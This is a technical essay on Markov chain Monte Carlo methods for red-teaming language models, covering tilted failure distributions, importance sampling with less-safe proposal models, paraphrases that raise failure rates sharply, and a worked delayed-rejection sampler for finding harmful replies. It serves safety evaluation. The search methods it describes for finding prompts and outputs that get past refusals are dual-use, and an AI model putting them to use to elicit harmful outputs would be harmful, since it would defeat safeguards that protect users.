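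Karan and Du report one measure of variety, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. Their sampler beat reinforcement learning on it for every k above 1 and matched the original model for large k. Zhou and colleagues found that Entropy-Cut MH kept about as much variety as ordinary sampling. But each attempt is a separate run with its own starting text, so the result shows only that separate chains end in different places. It would hold even if no chain crossed a low-probability valley.

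Fuzzing, a software testing method, is closer to what a red-teamer needs. It looks for bugs by feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs, which a tool makes by altering a set of initial examples. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the initial examples. These had to follow a strict grammar, and forcing a model to follow a grammar as it writes distorts its probabilities. The researchers corrected this using suffix resampling with MH, and compared three rules for choosing where to cut the text: uniformly at random, with more weight on places where the model is uncertain, and always at the beginning.

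They then ran the fuzzer for an hour from 100 examples per method and measured the share of each program's branches it reached. For the database engine SQLite, the fuzzer reached 28.26% of the branches from examples written under the grammar without MH, and 33.70% from examples produced with ten MH steps and uncertainty-weighted cuts. For a program that reads XML files, the share rose from 10.67% to 12.81%. Two MH steps brought little improvement.

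This suggests that MH over text can help find a wider range of behaviour. However, the comparison favours MH, because each method supplied the same number of examples and a ten-step chain generates several times as much text for each one. With the same computation, the simpler method could have produced several hundred examples instead of 100, which might have closed the gap.

Of the three cut rules, starting again from the beginning brought the samples closest to the target distribution but gave the lowest coverage. Uncertainty-weighted cuts gave the highest coverage, although the differences were fairly small. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that partial rewrites are better at producing variants of one input, which reach new branches of the code. In red-teaming, a variant of a harmful text may be a new failure type or merely a paraphrase, and neither p(x) nor the acceptance rule distinguishes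 between the two.

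## Sampling failures in proportion to their likelihood

The power distribution favours texts that a model is likely to write, whether or not they are harmful. A red-teamer can instead keep the model's own probabilities and either remove the harmless texts or give them less weight. A sampler with this target mostly finds the failures that ordinary users are most likely to meet, though an attacker may care about others. The red-teamer can use the samples to estimate how often the model will fail in use.

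Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* separates three aims: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Most research on likelihood-weighted sampling is about the third. Covering the different types of failure is a fourth aim, because a sampler can estimate the failure rate well while missing rare types.

### The failure distribution and the tilted distribution

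Write p(x) for the probability that a model answers a given prompt with the text x. Let h(x) be 1 if a judge marks x as a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure distribution is

π(x) = p(x) h(x) / μ,

where μ is the total probability of a failure. If one failure is ten times as likely as another in normal use, it is also ten times as common in this distribution. An MH sampler doesn't need to know μ.

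The difficulty is that π is zero for every harmless text. A chain that starts among harmless texts gets no guidance about which of them are closer to a failure. The tilted distribution avoids this by replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a graded score s(x):

π(x) = p(x) exp(β s(x)) / Z(β).

Here β sets the strength of the tilt and Z(β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model refuses a request 99.9% of the time, gives a partly harmful reply 0.099% of the time and a fully harmful one 0.001% of the time. If the judge scores these replies 0, 5 and 10, tilting changes their probabilities as follows.

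| β | Refusals | Partly harmful | Fully harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 0.099% | 0.001% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 10.8% | 16.1% |
| 2 | 0.02% | 0.45% | 99.5% |

Tilting also works well with suffix resampling. If the model writes at its ordinary temperature and all texts have the same length, its probabilities cancel and the chain accepts a rewrite y of x with probability min{1, exp(β[s(y) − s(x)])}. The sampler therefore only has to get continuations of a partly written reply and score them.

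The score has to be graded rather than binary. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, warn that tilting towards a safe-or-unsafe verdict is ineffective, because the distribution can't shift gradually. With a binary score, if one proposal in 100,000 is unsafe, a chain needs 100,000 proposals on average to find its first failure, however large β is. They suggest tilting towards a smoother stand-in, such as the number of words that hint at unsafe content. A refusal can also contain those words, so the choice of stand-in matters a great deal.

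### From samples to a failure rate

The simplest way to estimate μ is to draw many replies and count the failures. With n replies, the relative error is about 1/√(nμ), so measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within 10% takes around 10 million replies. Such low rates still matter, because a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, will produce one harmful reply a day on average.

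Importance sampling needs fewer replies. It draws texts from another distribution q, in which failures are more common, and corrects for the difference by counting each failure x as p(x)/q(x) of a failure and each harmless text as zero. The average is an unbiased estimate of μ, provided that q can produce every failure that p can. In the example above, fully harmful replies are about 16,000 times as common at β = 1 as at β = 0, so each one drawn at β = 1 would count as about 1/16,000 of a failure.

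The best q is the failure distribution itself. Every sample would then have weight μ, so a single draw would give the exact answer. But calculating that weight requires already knowing μ. MCMC does not solve this on its own, since it draws from a distribution without computing its normalising constant.

A tester can get round the problem by sampling at several values of β. The average of exp[(β′ − β) s(x)] over samples drawn at tilt β estimates the ratio Z(β′)/Z(β). Since Z(0) is 1, multiplying the ratios from β = 0 upwards gives an estimate of Z at every level. Each ratio is easy to estimate as long as neighbouring levels produce similar texts.

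Importance sampling can give a very inaccurate estimate if the proposal q rarely samples part of the failure distribution. Suppose a model produces failures of type A with probability 0.00006 and type B with probability 0.00004, so the true failure rate is 0.0001. The proposal produces A half the time but B only once in a million draws. With 1,000 draws, there is a 99.9% chance that B never appears. The estimate is then close to 0.00006, and the samples contain no sign that it is too low. If B does appear once, that draw has a weight of 40 and raises the estimate to about 0.04, some 400 times the true rate.

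*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and warns that it can happen even when the proposal produces many failures. It is the same difficulty as finding the modes in MCMC. Importance sampling doesn't require moving between failure types, but the proposal still has to produce failures of every type.

### Rare next tokens

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) first tried the Markov-chain version of this idea on a much simpler problem. The paper estimated how often models would choose a particular unlikely token after a random prompt. It drew each prompt token independently from a fixed distribution, such as English words or pieces of Python code. The models always chose their top-scoring next token, so all the randomness came from the prompt.

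Whether a language model outputs the target token is a yes-or-no event, but the token's logit provides a natural graded score. A logit is the number the model computes for each candidate token before it chooses one. Wu and Hilton tilted the distribution of prompts towards those with a high logit for the target token, then sampled from the tilted distribution with Metropolis-Hastings (MH).

Each proposal replaced one token of the prompt. To choose the replacement, the sampler used the gradient of the logit, calculated as if tokens could vary continuously. The gradient only roughly approximates the effect of each replacement, but the acceptance rule corrects for the errors.

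The target tokens had probabilities between 10^(−9) and 10^(−5), which Wu and Hilton had measured using about 4.3 billion random prompts for each model and type of prompt. Each method could then make only 65,536 model calls, too few for direct sampling to give a useful estimate. Importance sampling with MH did best on the largest model, which had four layers, but a simpler importance sampler that treated each prompt position separately did better on smaller models. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

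They point out that importance sampling of this kind amounts to red-teaming, since it has to find inputs that cause the rare event. Any red-teaming method can therefore be used to estimate probabilities, if its user can compute the weights. The reverse does not hold, because a good estimate of a failure rate may not help a red-teamer find examples. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, for instance, a red-teamer can easily estimate the chance of any particular output by treating the hash as random, but finding an input that produces it is computationally infeasible.

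The main limitation is that the event was a single token. A developer worried about a particular token could block it, but most harmful outputs depend on the meaning of a longer text.

### Children's stories that are hard to read

Dorman and colleagues sampled whole texts. They used TinyStories-8M, a model with a few million parameters trained on simple children's stories. They gave it the first 16 tokens of a story about a rhinoceros, and the model wrote the next 100 tokens.

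They used two scores. One was the logarithm of the text's probability. Tilting towards it gives p(x)^(1 + β), so the power distribution is a special case of the tilted distribution. The other was the automated readability index, which estimates the level of schooling a reader needs:

4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43.

Text that scores 1 suits a child of five or six, and text that scores 14 suits a university student. The model is supposed to write for children, so high-scoring text serves as a harmless example of unwanted behaviour.

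For each score, they used suffix resampling to run ten chains towards high values and ten towards low ones. Each chain went through ten levels of bias, starting with the weakest, and took 40,000 steps at each. This produced about 8 million texts per score. Each step generated 50 new tokens on average, so the total was about 400 million tokens. For comparison, they used the same number of tokens to draw 4.2 million texts directly from the model.

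Dorman and colleagues discarded the first tenth of each run. They also discarded any level where the chains disagreed too much, which roughly meant that the variance between the chains' average scores was more than a tenth of the variance within a chain. About 7 million texts remained. They then combined all the levels with 200,000 direct samples to reconstruct the model's own distribution of scores.

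The reconstruction reached probabilities several orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could. If none of 4.2 million direct samples has a given property, a tester can conclude only that its probability is probably below about 7 × 10^(−7). The reconstructed distribution of readability extended past anything in the training data. In repeats of the experiment with four other prompts, the reconstruction also did better than direct sampling in nearly every tail.

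The tail estimates are still rough. When Dorman and colleagues compared the full runs with half-length ones, some of these estimates changed by nearly their own size. They think these are probably of the right order of magnitude, and suggest that longer chains would help more than additional ones. Additional chains may be better for coverage, though.

The convergence test also uses only scores, so it can fail to detect poor coverage. Ten chains, each stuck on a different kind of difficult text, would pass if their scores were similar.

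### High scores from nonsense

Many of the texts with extreme readability scores were nonsense. In one, the model wrote the syllable "ru" dozens of times in a row. This scored high because the formula gives higher scores to text with longer words. A passage of 40 four-letter words in four sentences scores about 2.4, but adding one meaningless 120-letter word raises the score to about 15.9, above the level of a university student.

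The model also gave these texts a high probability. Once it has repeated a syllable many times, another repetition is the most likely continuation, so a long run of repetitions lowers the text's probability only slightly. The sampler was working correctly, because the target gives more weight to texts that are both probable and high-scoring. In red-teaming, a judge with a similar weakness would lead the sampler to texts that no person would call harmful.

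Chains with a strong bias towards high readability scores often got stuck in these repetitive texts. Suffix resampling makes escape difficult because a late cut leaves most of the repetition in place, and after a cut early enough to remove it, the model usually writes an ordinary story with a low score. With β = 1, for example, the chain would accept a drop from 15 to 3 about six times in a million. Dorman and colleagues had already capped the score at 15 to make rejections less common. They suggest parallel tempering or models that can rewrite the middle of a text as possible remedies, but they tested neither.

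The study shows that MCMC can estimate the probability of rare scores from a small model with one prompt at a time. This falls far short of finding distinct harmful outputs, and the study was not designed to measure how many kinds of unusual text the chains found. The computation looks feasible on a larger scale, however. Dorman and colleagues estimate that the same analysis of Google's Gemini would take about one second of Gemini's worldwide processing in 2025.

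### A less safe model as the proposal

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to actual safety failures without using a Markov chain. They began by asking five models the same 313 harmful questions 10,000 times each. The table compares these runs with a single reply in which the model always chose its most probable next token.

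| Questions with at least one harmful reply | Single reply | 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of replies sampled can change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful replies to fewer questions than Qwen2.5-7B, but to more after about 1,000 replies per question.

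The figures for 10,000 replies depend heavily on the judge, which was another language model. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 on average, it would flag at least one reply to 63% of questions even if the model being tested never failed. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes, and these mistakes matter more as true failures become rarer.

To estimate each question's failure rate with fewer replies, they sampled from a less safe version of the same model. They made this version by adjusting the model's internal activations, and blended it with the original to keep the two close. A stronger adjustment produces more failures, but it also makes the replies less typical of the original model, so the importance weights become more uneven. They therefore searched for the mixture that should give the least variable estimates.

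The method matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. According to Angell and colleagues, it can estimate a failure rate of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies, whereas direct sampling with 500 replies would find no failure 95% of the time. They got similar results for flattery and invented facts, and the gains were largest where these failures were rare.

The comparison left out questions for which 10,000 direct replies contained no failure, even though importance sampling would be most useful for them. For one question, the estimated rate for Phi-4 was 5 × 10^(−12), which is too low to verify by direct sampling. The estimate for Qwen2.5-7B on the same question was zero, which means only that the less safe version had produced no harmful reply either.

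The main risk is missing some types of failure. A less safe version might fail in the same ways as the original model, only more often, or it might produce too many failures of some types and too few of others. Blending in the original model gives every type some chance of appearing, but a type that is rare in both may still be absent from 500 replies.

Small changes to a question's wording also had a large effect on the failure rate. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 questions. For one question, a paraphrase raised the estimated failure rate of Llama-3.1-8B from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. The highest of 25 uncertain estimates tends to be too high, but direct sampling confirmed the pattern. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each prompt 100 times for 100 of the questions, it gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the original wordings and 61%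 of the worst paraphrases. Moving between prompts may therefore be more productive for red-teaming than repeatedly sampling replies to one prompt.

Angell and colleagues also used the failure rates to predict the worst case among new questions. If 1% of questions have a failure rate above some threshold, the chance that 100 new questions include at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The predictions were accurate, but the paraphrases had been split at random into a test set and a set of "unseen" questions. Most unseen questions therefore had close paraphrases in the test set, which made prediction easier than for truly new questions.

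Unlike the chains that Dorman and colleagues used, this approach gives independent samples and cannot get stuck, but it requires access to the model's weights and a proposal built in advance. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need a purpose-built proposal. The method uses the original model to generate many replies in parallel, and periodically shifts computation towards the partial replies that look more likely to end in a failure. This should work best when failures can be recognised early, because a failure type that looks harmless until its last few words would get little of the computation.

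### Failures of autonomous systems

Engineers who test robots and vehicles have been sampling failure distributions for longer than people who red-team language models, and they have several advantages. In *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023) simulated a car approaching a pedestrian, a spacecraft landing on the Moon and a controller balancing a pole. Each sample was a sequence of disturbances, such as sensor errors or sudden movements by the pedestrian. Small disturbances were more probable than large ones, so the sampler favored failures that small disturbances could cause.

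For any safe run, the simulator could measure how close the system had come to failing, for instance by the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian. Delecki and colleagues used this measure to smooth the sharp edge of the failure distribution, much as a graded score does in the tilted distribution. The simulator was also differentiable, so it could calculate how a slight change to each disturbance would alter the outcome. This let the researchers use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which needs the slope of the density.

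In the car simulation, 78% of the samples were collisions, compared with 0.05% for direct sampling. The two rival methods found only collisions caused by sensor errors. The sampler found those too, as well as collisions in which the car had stopped and the pedestrian walked into it.

Delecki and colleagues expected that a single chain might stay on one mode, so they ran 10 to 30 chains from different starting points. The variety of failures they found therefore did not depend on chains crossing between modes. For the lunar lander, which had several isolated failure modes, they first ran a separate search to choose the starting points.

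Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, used a tilted distribution to test drone swarms and power grids, with the cost of a failure as the score. They ran many chains in parallel and increased the tilt gradually to help them reach separated modes, but found that the gradual increase was not always necessary.

A sampler gets much less guidance when it searches over text, because text has no true gradient and a judge's score may not show how close a harmless reply is to a harmful one. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting et al., 2024) removes the need for gradients by training a diffusion model, the kind of system that generates images from noise, to produce disturbances that lead to failure.

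They compared the diffusion model with a reinforcement-learning attacker on another lunar lander. The attacker caused a failure in 91% of its attempts and the diffusion model in 67%. To measure coverage, they collected 1,000 real failures by direct sampling, which took 2 billion simulations, and counted how many had a close match among each method's failures. The diffusion model matched 88% of them and the attacker only 3%. But the diffusion model relied on a graded measure of how close each run came to failing. Its training began with ordinary disturbances and moved towards failure in stages, each using the runs that had come closest.

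## A delayed-rejection sampler for red-teaming, worked through

The samplers that researchers have used to estimate failure rates do not retry after a rejection. Adding a retry is easy in theory, and we can predict its effect from the acceptance rule. It does little for a sampler that searches over a model's replies to one prompt, because such a sampler has no region of low probability to cross. It can do more for a sampler that makes small edits to the prompt.

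### The two attempts

Fix one prompt, and let x be the model's current reply. The target is the tilted distribution, π(x) ∝ p(x) exp(β s(x)), where p(x) is the probability that the model writes x and s(x) is the judge's score. One step goes like this:

1. Ask the model for a completely new reply, y₁. Accept it with probability min{1, exp(β[s(y₁) − s(x)])}.
2. If the chain rejects y₁, make a second proposal, y₂. With probability N, keep the first five tokens of y₁ and have the model write a new ending. Otherwise, ask for another completely new reply.
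3. Accept y₂ with the second-stage probability of delayed rejection. If the chain rejects it too, stay at x.

The model's probabilities cancel in the first acceptance rule, as they do in suffix resampling.

The chain always accepts a first proposal that scores at least as high as x. While it is at a refusal with the lowest possible score, it accepts every first proposal and never retries, so delayed rejection can't help it find its first failure. Retries begin once the chain has reached a harmful reply and starts rejecting refusals.

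From then on, the main question is how easily the chain moves between failures with equal scores. Ties are common with a coarse judge. The one Angell and colleagues used gives only five scores, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they count a score of 0.75 or more as harmful.

### New replies have no valley to cross

The harmful replies to a prompt seem to form separate groups. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* plotted embeddings of 1,024 replies from Llama-2-13B-Chat to harmful prompts. For most prompts, the unsafe replies formed compact clusters that were largely separate from the safe ones. A sampler that changed one word at a time might take a very long time to move between clusters.

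A completely new reply can land in any cluster, with the same probability wherever the chain is now, so the depth of the valley between clusters doesn't matter. The number of draws needed depends on how often the model produces a failure. If it does so once in 10,000 replies, the chain needs 10,000 draws on average to find one. If the failures are of two equally common types, a chain at one type needs 20,000 draws on average to reach the other. Direct sampling needs the same number of draws in both cases.

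The spectral gap leads to the same conclusion. According to Łatuszyński and colleagues, a chain whose proposals ignore its current state has a gap of 1/w, where w is the largest value of the target density divided by the proposal density. If the failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and all failures score equally, a tilt that makes half of the target harmful gives w = 0.5/0.0001 = 5,000, and a stronger tilt raises w towards 10,000.

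Since neither proposal depends on x, a tester could generate all the first and second attempts in advance and run the accept-reject steps afterwards. Those steps would determine how many times each failure counts in the final sample, but they could not add a failure missing from the batch, so the chain does not improve coverage.

### How often the chain accepts the retry

Suppose the chain is at one failure, x, and the retry produces another, y₂, with the same score and a different opening. Most of the second-stage formula cancels. The chance of drawing y₁ first is p(y₁) from either end, and the chance of rejecting it depends only on scores, which are equal. This leaves

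α₂ = min{1, [p(y₂) q₂(y₂, y₁, x)] / [p(x) q₂(x, y₁, y₂)]}.

Let P be the probability that the model writes the five kept tokens. If y₂ begins with those tokens, the retry can produce it in two ways. It can keep the opening and write the rest, which has probability p(y₂)/P, or write the whole reply from scratch, which has probability p(y₂). Together,

q₂(x, y₁, y₂) = p(y₂) × [N/P + (1 − N)].

The return trip has to get from y₁ to x. Since x has a different opening, only a completely new reply can do that, so q₂(y₂, y₁, x) = (1 − N) p(x). Substituting both gives

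α₂ = (1 − N) / [(1 − N) + N/P].

If, for example, each of the five tokens has probability 0.3, then P = 0.3⁵ = 0.00243. With N = 0.5, the acceptance probability is 0.5/(0.5 + 205.8), or about 0.24%. If the retry never draws a completely new reply (N = 1), the acceptance probability is zero. Trias and colleagues had the same problem with their long jumps and short steps and also solved it by mixing the two.

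In this case, however, mixing doesn't make the short moves useful. The table follows one particular y₂ that shares its opening with y₁.

| N | Chance of proposing y₂, relative to a new reply | Chance of accepting it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 42 | 2.1% | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 206 | 0.24% | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 370 | 0.027% | 0.1 |
| 1 | 412 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is always 1 − N. Keeping the opening makes the sampler propose y₂ far more often, but the acceptance rule cancels that advantage entirely. Only completely new replies move the chain between the two failures, and each retry that keeps the opening takes the place of one, so the best value of N for moving between them is zero.

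A higher score can make up for the loss. With N = 0.5 and β = 2, the chain always accepts y₂ if y₁ was a refusal and y₂ scores about three points higher than x. The retry can therefore help a chain move from a mild failure to a worse one, but not between equally bad ones.

### A second chance for near misses

So far, the retry ignores how close y₁ came to being harmful. *Eryn* describes delayed rejection as a small search around rejected points that makes a good candidate easier to find, and such a search should work better around promising points. Suppose that one reply in 1,000 starts by going along with the request and the rest are refusals. One in ten of the replies that start this way turns out harmful, so the overall failure rate is again 1 in 10,000.

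| Strategy | Average replies per failure found |
|---|---|
| Completely new replies only | 10,000 |
| One new ending for every harmless reply | 10,500 |
| One new ending for each near miss | 5,300 |
| New endings for each near miss until one is harmful | 1,000 |

Giving every harmless reply a new ending is slightly worse than direct sampling, because nearly all of them are refusals and a refusal's opening usually leads to another refusal. If the judge can recognise near misses, one new ending for each of them almost halves the work, and persistence reduces it tenfold. (Several endings to the same opening may well be variants of one failure, so it makes sense to stop at the first.)

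The search in the table needs no Markov chain. Turning it into a valid sampler is harder, since a retry that always keeps the opening has an acceptance probability of zero. Green and Mira's general version of delayed rejection offers a way out, because the return trip may pass through a different rejected reply. After drawing y₂, the sampler takes the opening of x and has the model write one new ending for it. Call this reference reply z. The return trip then starts at y₂, draws z, rejects it, keeps its opening and writes the rest of x. All the model's probabilities cancel, and the acceptance probability becomes

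min{1, exp(β[s(y₂) − s(x)]) × (1 − α₁(y₂, z)) / (1 − α₁(x, y₁))},

or zero if z is not a near miss, since the sampler would not have retried from there.

In the example, z is a near miss nine times out of ten. When it is, the chain always accepts an equally harmful y₂, provided all near misses score the same. Delayed rejection therefore raises the chain's chance of moving to another failure from 1 in 10,000 per step to 1.81 in 10,000. This adds almost no work because near misses are rare, but the gain is much smaller than the tenfold gain from simply searching. A red-teamer who only wants coverage would record y₂ at once and skip z.

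Improving the first proposal would help more than any retry. Angell and colleagues built less safe proposal models, some of which write only the first few tokens of a reply before the original model continues it. If such a model wrote a compliant opening half the time instead of once in 1,000, and the original model still completed one in ten of those openings with a failure, one proposal in 20 would be harmful. The tester could still miss any type of failure whose openings the altered model rarely wrote.

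### Prompts edited token by token

A sampler can also search over prompts. The state x is then a prompt, and the target is r(x) exp(β s(x)), where r(x) measures how natural the prompt is and s(x) is the score of the model's reply. Wu and Hilton used a chain of this kind that replaced one token at a time. Such a chain has to cross regions where the target is low, because two replacements may raise the target together when neither does alone.

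The paper's example is a score that is high only when the last two tokens of the prompt are the same. Suppose each of those tokens can be any of 1,000 equally natural tokens, and mismatched prompts have 1/100,000 the density of matched ones. Every matched pair is a separate mode, since changing either token alone breaks the match. A plain chain that edits one of these two tokens at each step needs about 100,000 steps to accept a mismatch. It then moves among mismatched prompts for about 1,000 more steps before it finds a new match.

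Delayed rejection can apply the second edit to the rejected prompt, as Moursy and Pol do with their maps of the sky. If the first edit produces a mismatch, the retry replaces the other token, and one of the 999 possible replacements restores the match. The rejected prompt is one edit away from both the current prompt and the new match, so the forward and reverse proposals are equally likely and the chain always accepts a new match. At two evaluations per step, reaching another mode takes about 2,000 evaluations.

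| Sampler | Average evaluations to reach another matched pair |
|---|---|
| One edit per step | 101,000 |
| One edit, then a second edit if rejected | 2,000 |
| One edit or two simultaneous edits, with equal probability | 2,000 |

The retry is about 50 times as fast as the plain chain, but making two edits at once works just as well. The speedup comes from changing both tokens before the sampler decides whether to move, not from using the mismatched prompt's score. The retry also helps only when mismatched prompts are far less probable than matched ones. If they were only 100 times less probable, the plain chain and delayed rejection would both take about 1,100 evaluations.

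Delayed rejection does better than simultaneous edits if it uses information from the rejected prompt. With access to the model's weights, the sampler could compute the gradient of the score at that prompt and use it to choose the second edit. If this raised the chance of restoring the match to 1 in 50, in both directions, delayed rejection would need about 100 evaluations. Simultaneous edits guided by the same gradient would need about 150, so the retry's gain over them would be about 50%, which is its maximum.

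Even then, a person would probably count all 1,000 matched pairs as the same failure. Each pair is a separate mode, so a sampler could keep moving between modes without finding another type of failure.

It is unclear how common deep valleys are in real prompt spaces. Angell and colleagues found sharp changes in failure rate between paraphrases. A landscape with steep valleys would produce such changes, but they also mean that a single rewrite of the whole prompt can cross the valleys. Asking a model to paraphrase a prompt is roughly like asking it for a new reply when searching over outputs.

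Researchers also disagree about whether to search prompts or outputs. The results on paraphrases favour prompts, but *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* argues for outputs. It reports that its method of sampling diverse replies came close to the success rate of sampling 1,024 full replies, with 8% to 29% of the computation. On one combination of model and test set, the method was also more effective than five programs that search for adversarial prompts, and used less computation. Combining the two kinds of search covered more failures than either alone. The two findings are compatible, since a tester could use a little computation to paraphrase a prompt and then sample many replies to each version.

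### The closest published tests

No published experiment appears to have used delayed rejection on a language model, for red-teaming or anything else. The closest work uses delayed acceptance, which has a similar name but almost the opposite purpose. It puts each proposal through a test that takes little compute before one that takes more, whereas delayed rejection makes another proposal after a failed test.

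*Delayed Acceptance Slice Sampling* (2025) gives the rule for proposals that already balance with respect to the background distribution. Let f(x) be the expensive part of the target density and g(x) a cheap approximation to it. The chain accepts y with probability

min{1, g(y)/g(x)} × min{1, [f(y)/g(y)] / [f(x)/g(x)]}.

Delayed acceptance computes f(y) only if y passes a first test based on an approximation, and a second test corrects for the approximation's errors. The probability of passing both tests is never larger than the ordinary acceptance probability, so the chain is no more likely to move at each step. The only gain is that each step takes less computation.

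Cao, Betancourt and colleagues, in *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, added a screening test of this kind to Wu and Hilton's token-editing chain. A quick gradient-based check discards poor edits before the model evaluates them. On a one-layer model, this reduced the running time by 16.4% with about the same accuracy. On GPT-2, both the original and the screened sampler gave estimates far from the true values. Cao and colleagues suspect that the chain rarely reached the rare event within its budget of model calls. Screening probably would not fix this, because it only saves computation on bad proposals and does not help produce good ones.

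*Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses MCMC to search for attacks but keeps only the best sample from each run, so it doesn't show how varied the other samples were.

### When the score is noisy

The acceptance rules assume the sampler can compute s(x) exactly. A language model used as a judge may score the same reply differently each time. If x is a prompt, the target model's reply also varies. Deployed models normally have this randomness, although Wu and Hilton's models did not.

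Pseudo-marginal MCMC handles this kind of noise by replacing the target density with an estimate that is never negative and is correct on average. When the chain accepts a state, it stores that state's estimate and reuses it until it moves to another state. The chain then has exactly the right target. The estimate can be written as π(x)w, where w is a random error with an average of 1. If we treat the pair (x, w) as the state, the chain is ordinary Metropolis-Hastings with a target proportional to π(x) × w × (the probability of drawing w). Averaging over w leaves π(x). This argument would fail if the chain drew a new estimate for the current state at every step.

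The same argument applies to delayed rejection if the sampler scores y₁ once and uses that score for both the forward and reverse moves. *Efficient computational strategies for doubly intractable problems* (2014) already uses delayed rejection on targets that cannot be computed exactly, in models of social networks.

The main difficulty for red-teaming is that the estimate has to be right on average for exp(β s), not for s. If the judge's errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, they multiply the average of exp(β s) by exp(β²σ²/2). This factor cancels if σ is the same for every text, but otherwise the chain favours texts whose scores vary more. With β = 2, a text with σ = 1 appears about 7.4 times as often as an equally harmful text with σ = 0.

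Noise also makes chains stick. Suppose the target is proportional to each prompt's failure rate, which the tester estimates from ten replies. For a prompt that fails 1% of the time, the estimate is zero about 90% of the time and at least 10% otherwise. The chain can only settle on such a prompt after overestimating its failure rate at least tenfold. It then rejects about nine in ten equally good prompts because their estimates are zero. Delayed rejection would retry after many of these rejections, even though the first proposal was as good as the current prompt. Scoring more replies per prompt would be a better use of the same queries.

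Pseudo-marginal MCMC corrects only for random error, so it doesn't correct for a judge's consistent bias, such as always giving high scores to some harmless kind of text.

### What the sampler needs from the model

A tester's access to the model limits which version they can run. Dorman and colleagues point out that suffix resampling with the model's own proposals needs only its completions, so outside researchers can do it through an ordinary API. If the cut position is random and the replies vary in length, the acceptance ratio also includes the old length divided by the new one, which is easy to compute. More elaborate proposals require the probability of each token.

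The retry that mixes new endings with new replies is one of these, because its acceptance rule contains P. The version with a reference reply needs only scores, since everything else cancels. Both versions require an interface that lets the user supply the beginning of the model's answer, so neither works with a service that accepts only a prompt and returns a finished reply. Prompt editing works with such a service if the tester's own software generates the edits, but delayed rejection's advantage in prompt editing came from gradients, which require the model's weights.

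The other constraint is the number of queries to the target model. A smaller first judge could reduce the computation needed for scoring, but when the sampler searches over replies, the target model has to generate each reply before any judge can score it. Screening saves calls to the target model only if the search is over prompts and a smaller model can predict which prompts are worth trying. Delayed rejection makes its attempts one after another, so at five seconds each, the 2,000 evaluations in the matched-pair example would take nearly three hours in one chain. Separate chains making edits at the same time could divide those evaluations among them and find a first new pair much sooner.

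## Where a likelihood-based target and an adversarial aim part

Delayed rejection can change how fast a chain reaches its target distribution, but not the target itself. Even a perfect sampler would draw failures in proportion to their likelihood and score, which is only partly what a red-teamer wants. The red-teamer can partly fix this by changing the target, but that has drawbacks.

### Proportion and coverage

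Dorman and colleagues distinguish estimating how often rare events occur from exploring what they are like. Sampling by likelihood suits estimation, but for exploration it puts most of the samples on whatever is common.

Suppose a model's failures fall into four types, which make up 0.90, 0.08, 0.015 and 0.005 of the target. How many independent draws does it take to see all four? This is the coupon collector's problem, which *The mean and variance in coupons required to complete a collection* (2020) treats for equal and unequal probabilities. To get the average, add up 1/p for every type, subtract 1/(p + p′) for every pair, add the same term for every group of three, and subtract it for all four together:

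280.3 − 75.5 + 13.1 − 1 ≈ 217 draws.

If the four types were equally common, a tester would need 8.3 draws on average to see them all. Nearly all of the extra draws are spent waiting for the rarest type. Even after 217 draws, there is a 34% chance of not having seen it, and a tester who wants to be 95% sure of seeing all four needs about 600 draws. A Markov chain would normally need more, because its successive samples resemble each other.

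A developer may reasonably answer that 217 draws are not many, and that finding the most common failures first is the right order if all failures do equal damage. Sampling failures in proportion to their probability also helps the tester decide when to stop. The chance that the next draw shows a new type is roughly the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of draws (the Good–Turing estimate). With three such types in 1,000 draws, the chance is about 0.3%. This estimate requires independent draws from a fixed distribution, so it no longer holds if the tester starts favouring rare types. But the number of draws needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the rarest type, and the developer's answer is much less convincing if that type appears only once in a million draws.

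### Severity and the attacker's choice

Some failures do more damage than others. Suppose a mild failure has probability 1 in 1,000 and a failure 1,000 times as serious has probability 1 in 10 million. Sampling failures in proportion to their likelihood finds the serious one about once in 10,000 samples, although it accounts for an eleventh of the expected harm.

This is easy to fix if someone can quantify severity. The target should be p(x) × severity(x), which is the tilted distribution with β = 1 and the logarithm of severity as the score. The serious failure then makes up 9% of the samples. Likelihood is the correct weight for a developer worried about ordinary users, because expected harm in deployment is probability times damage.

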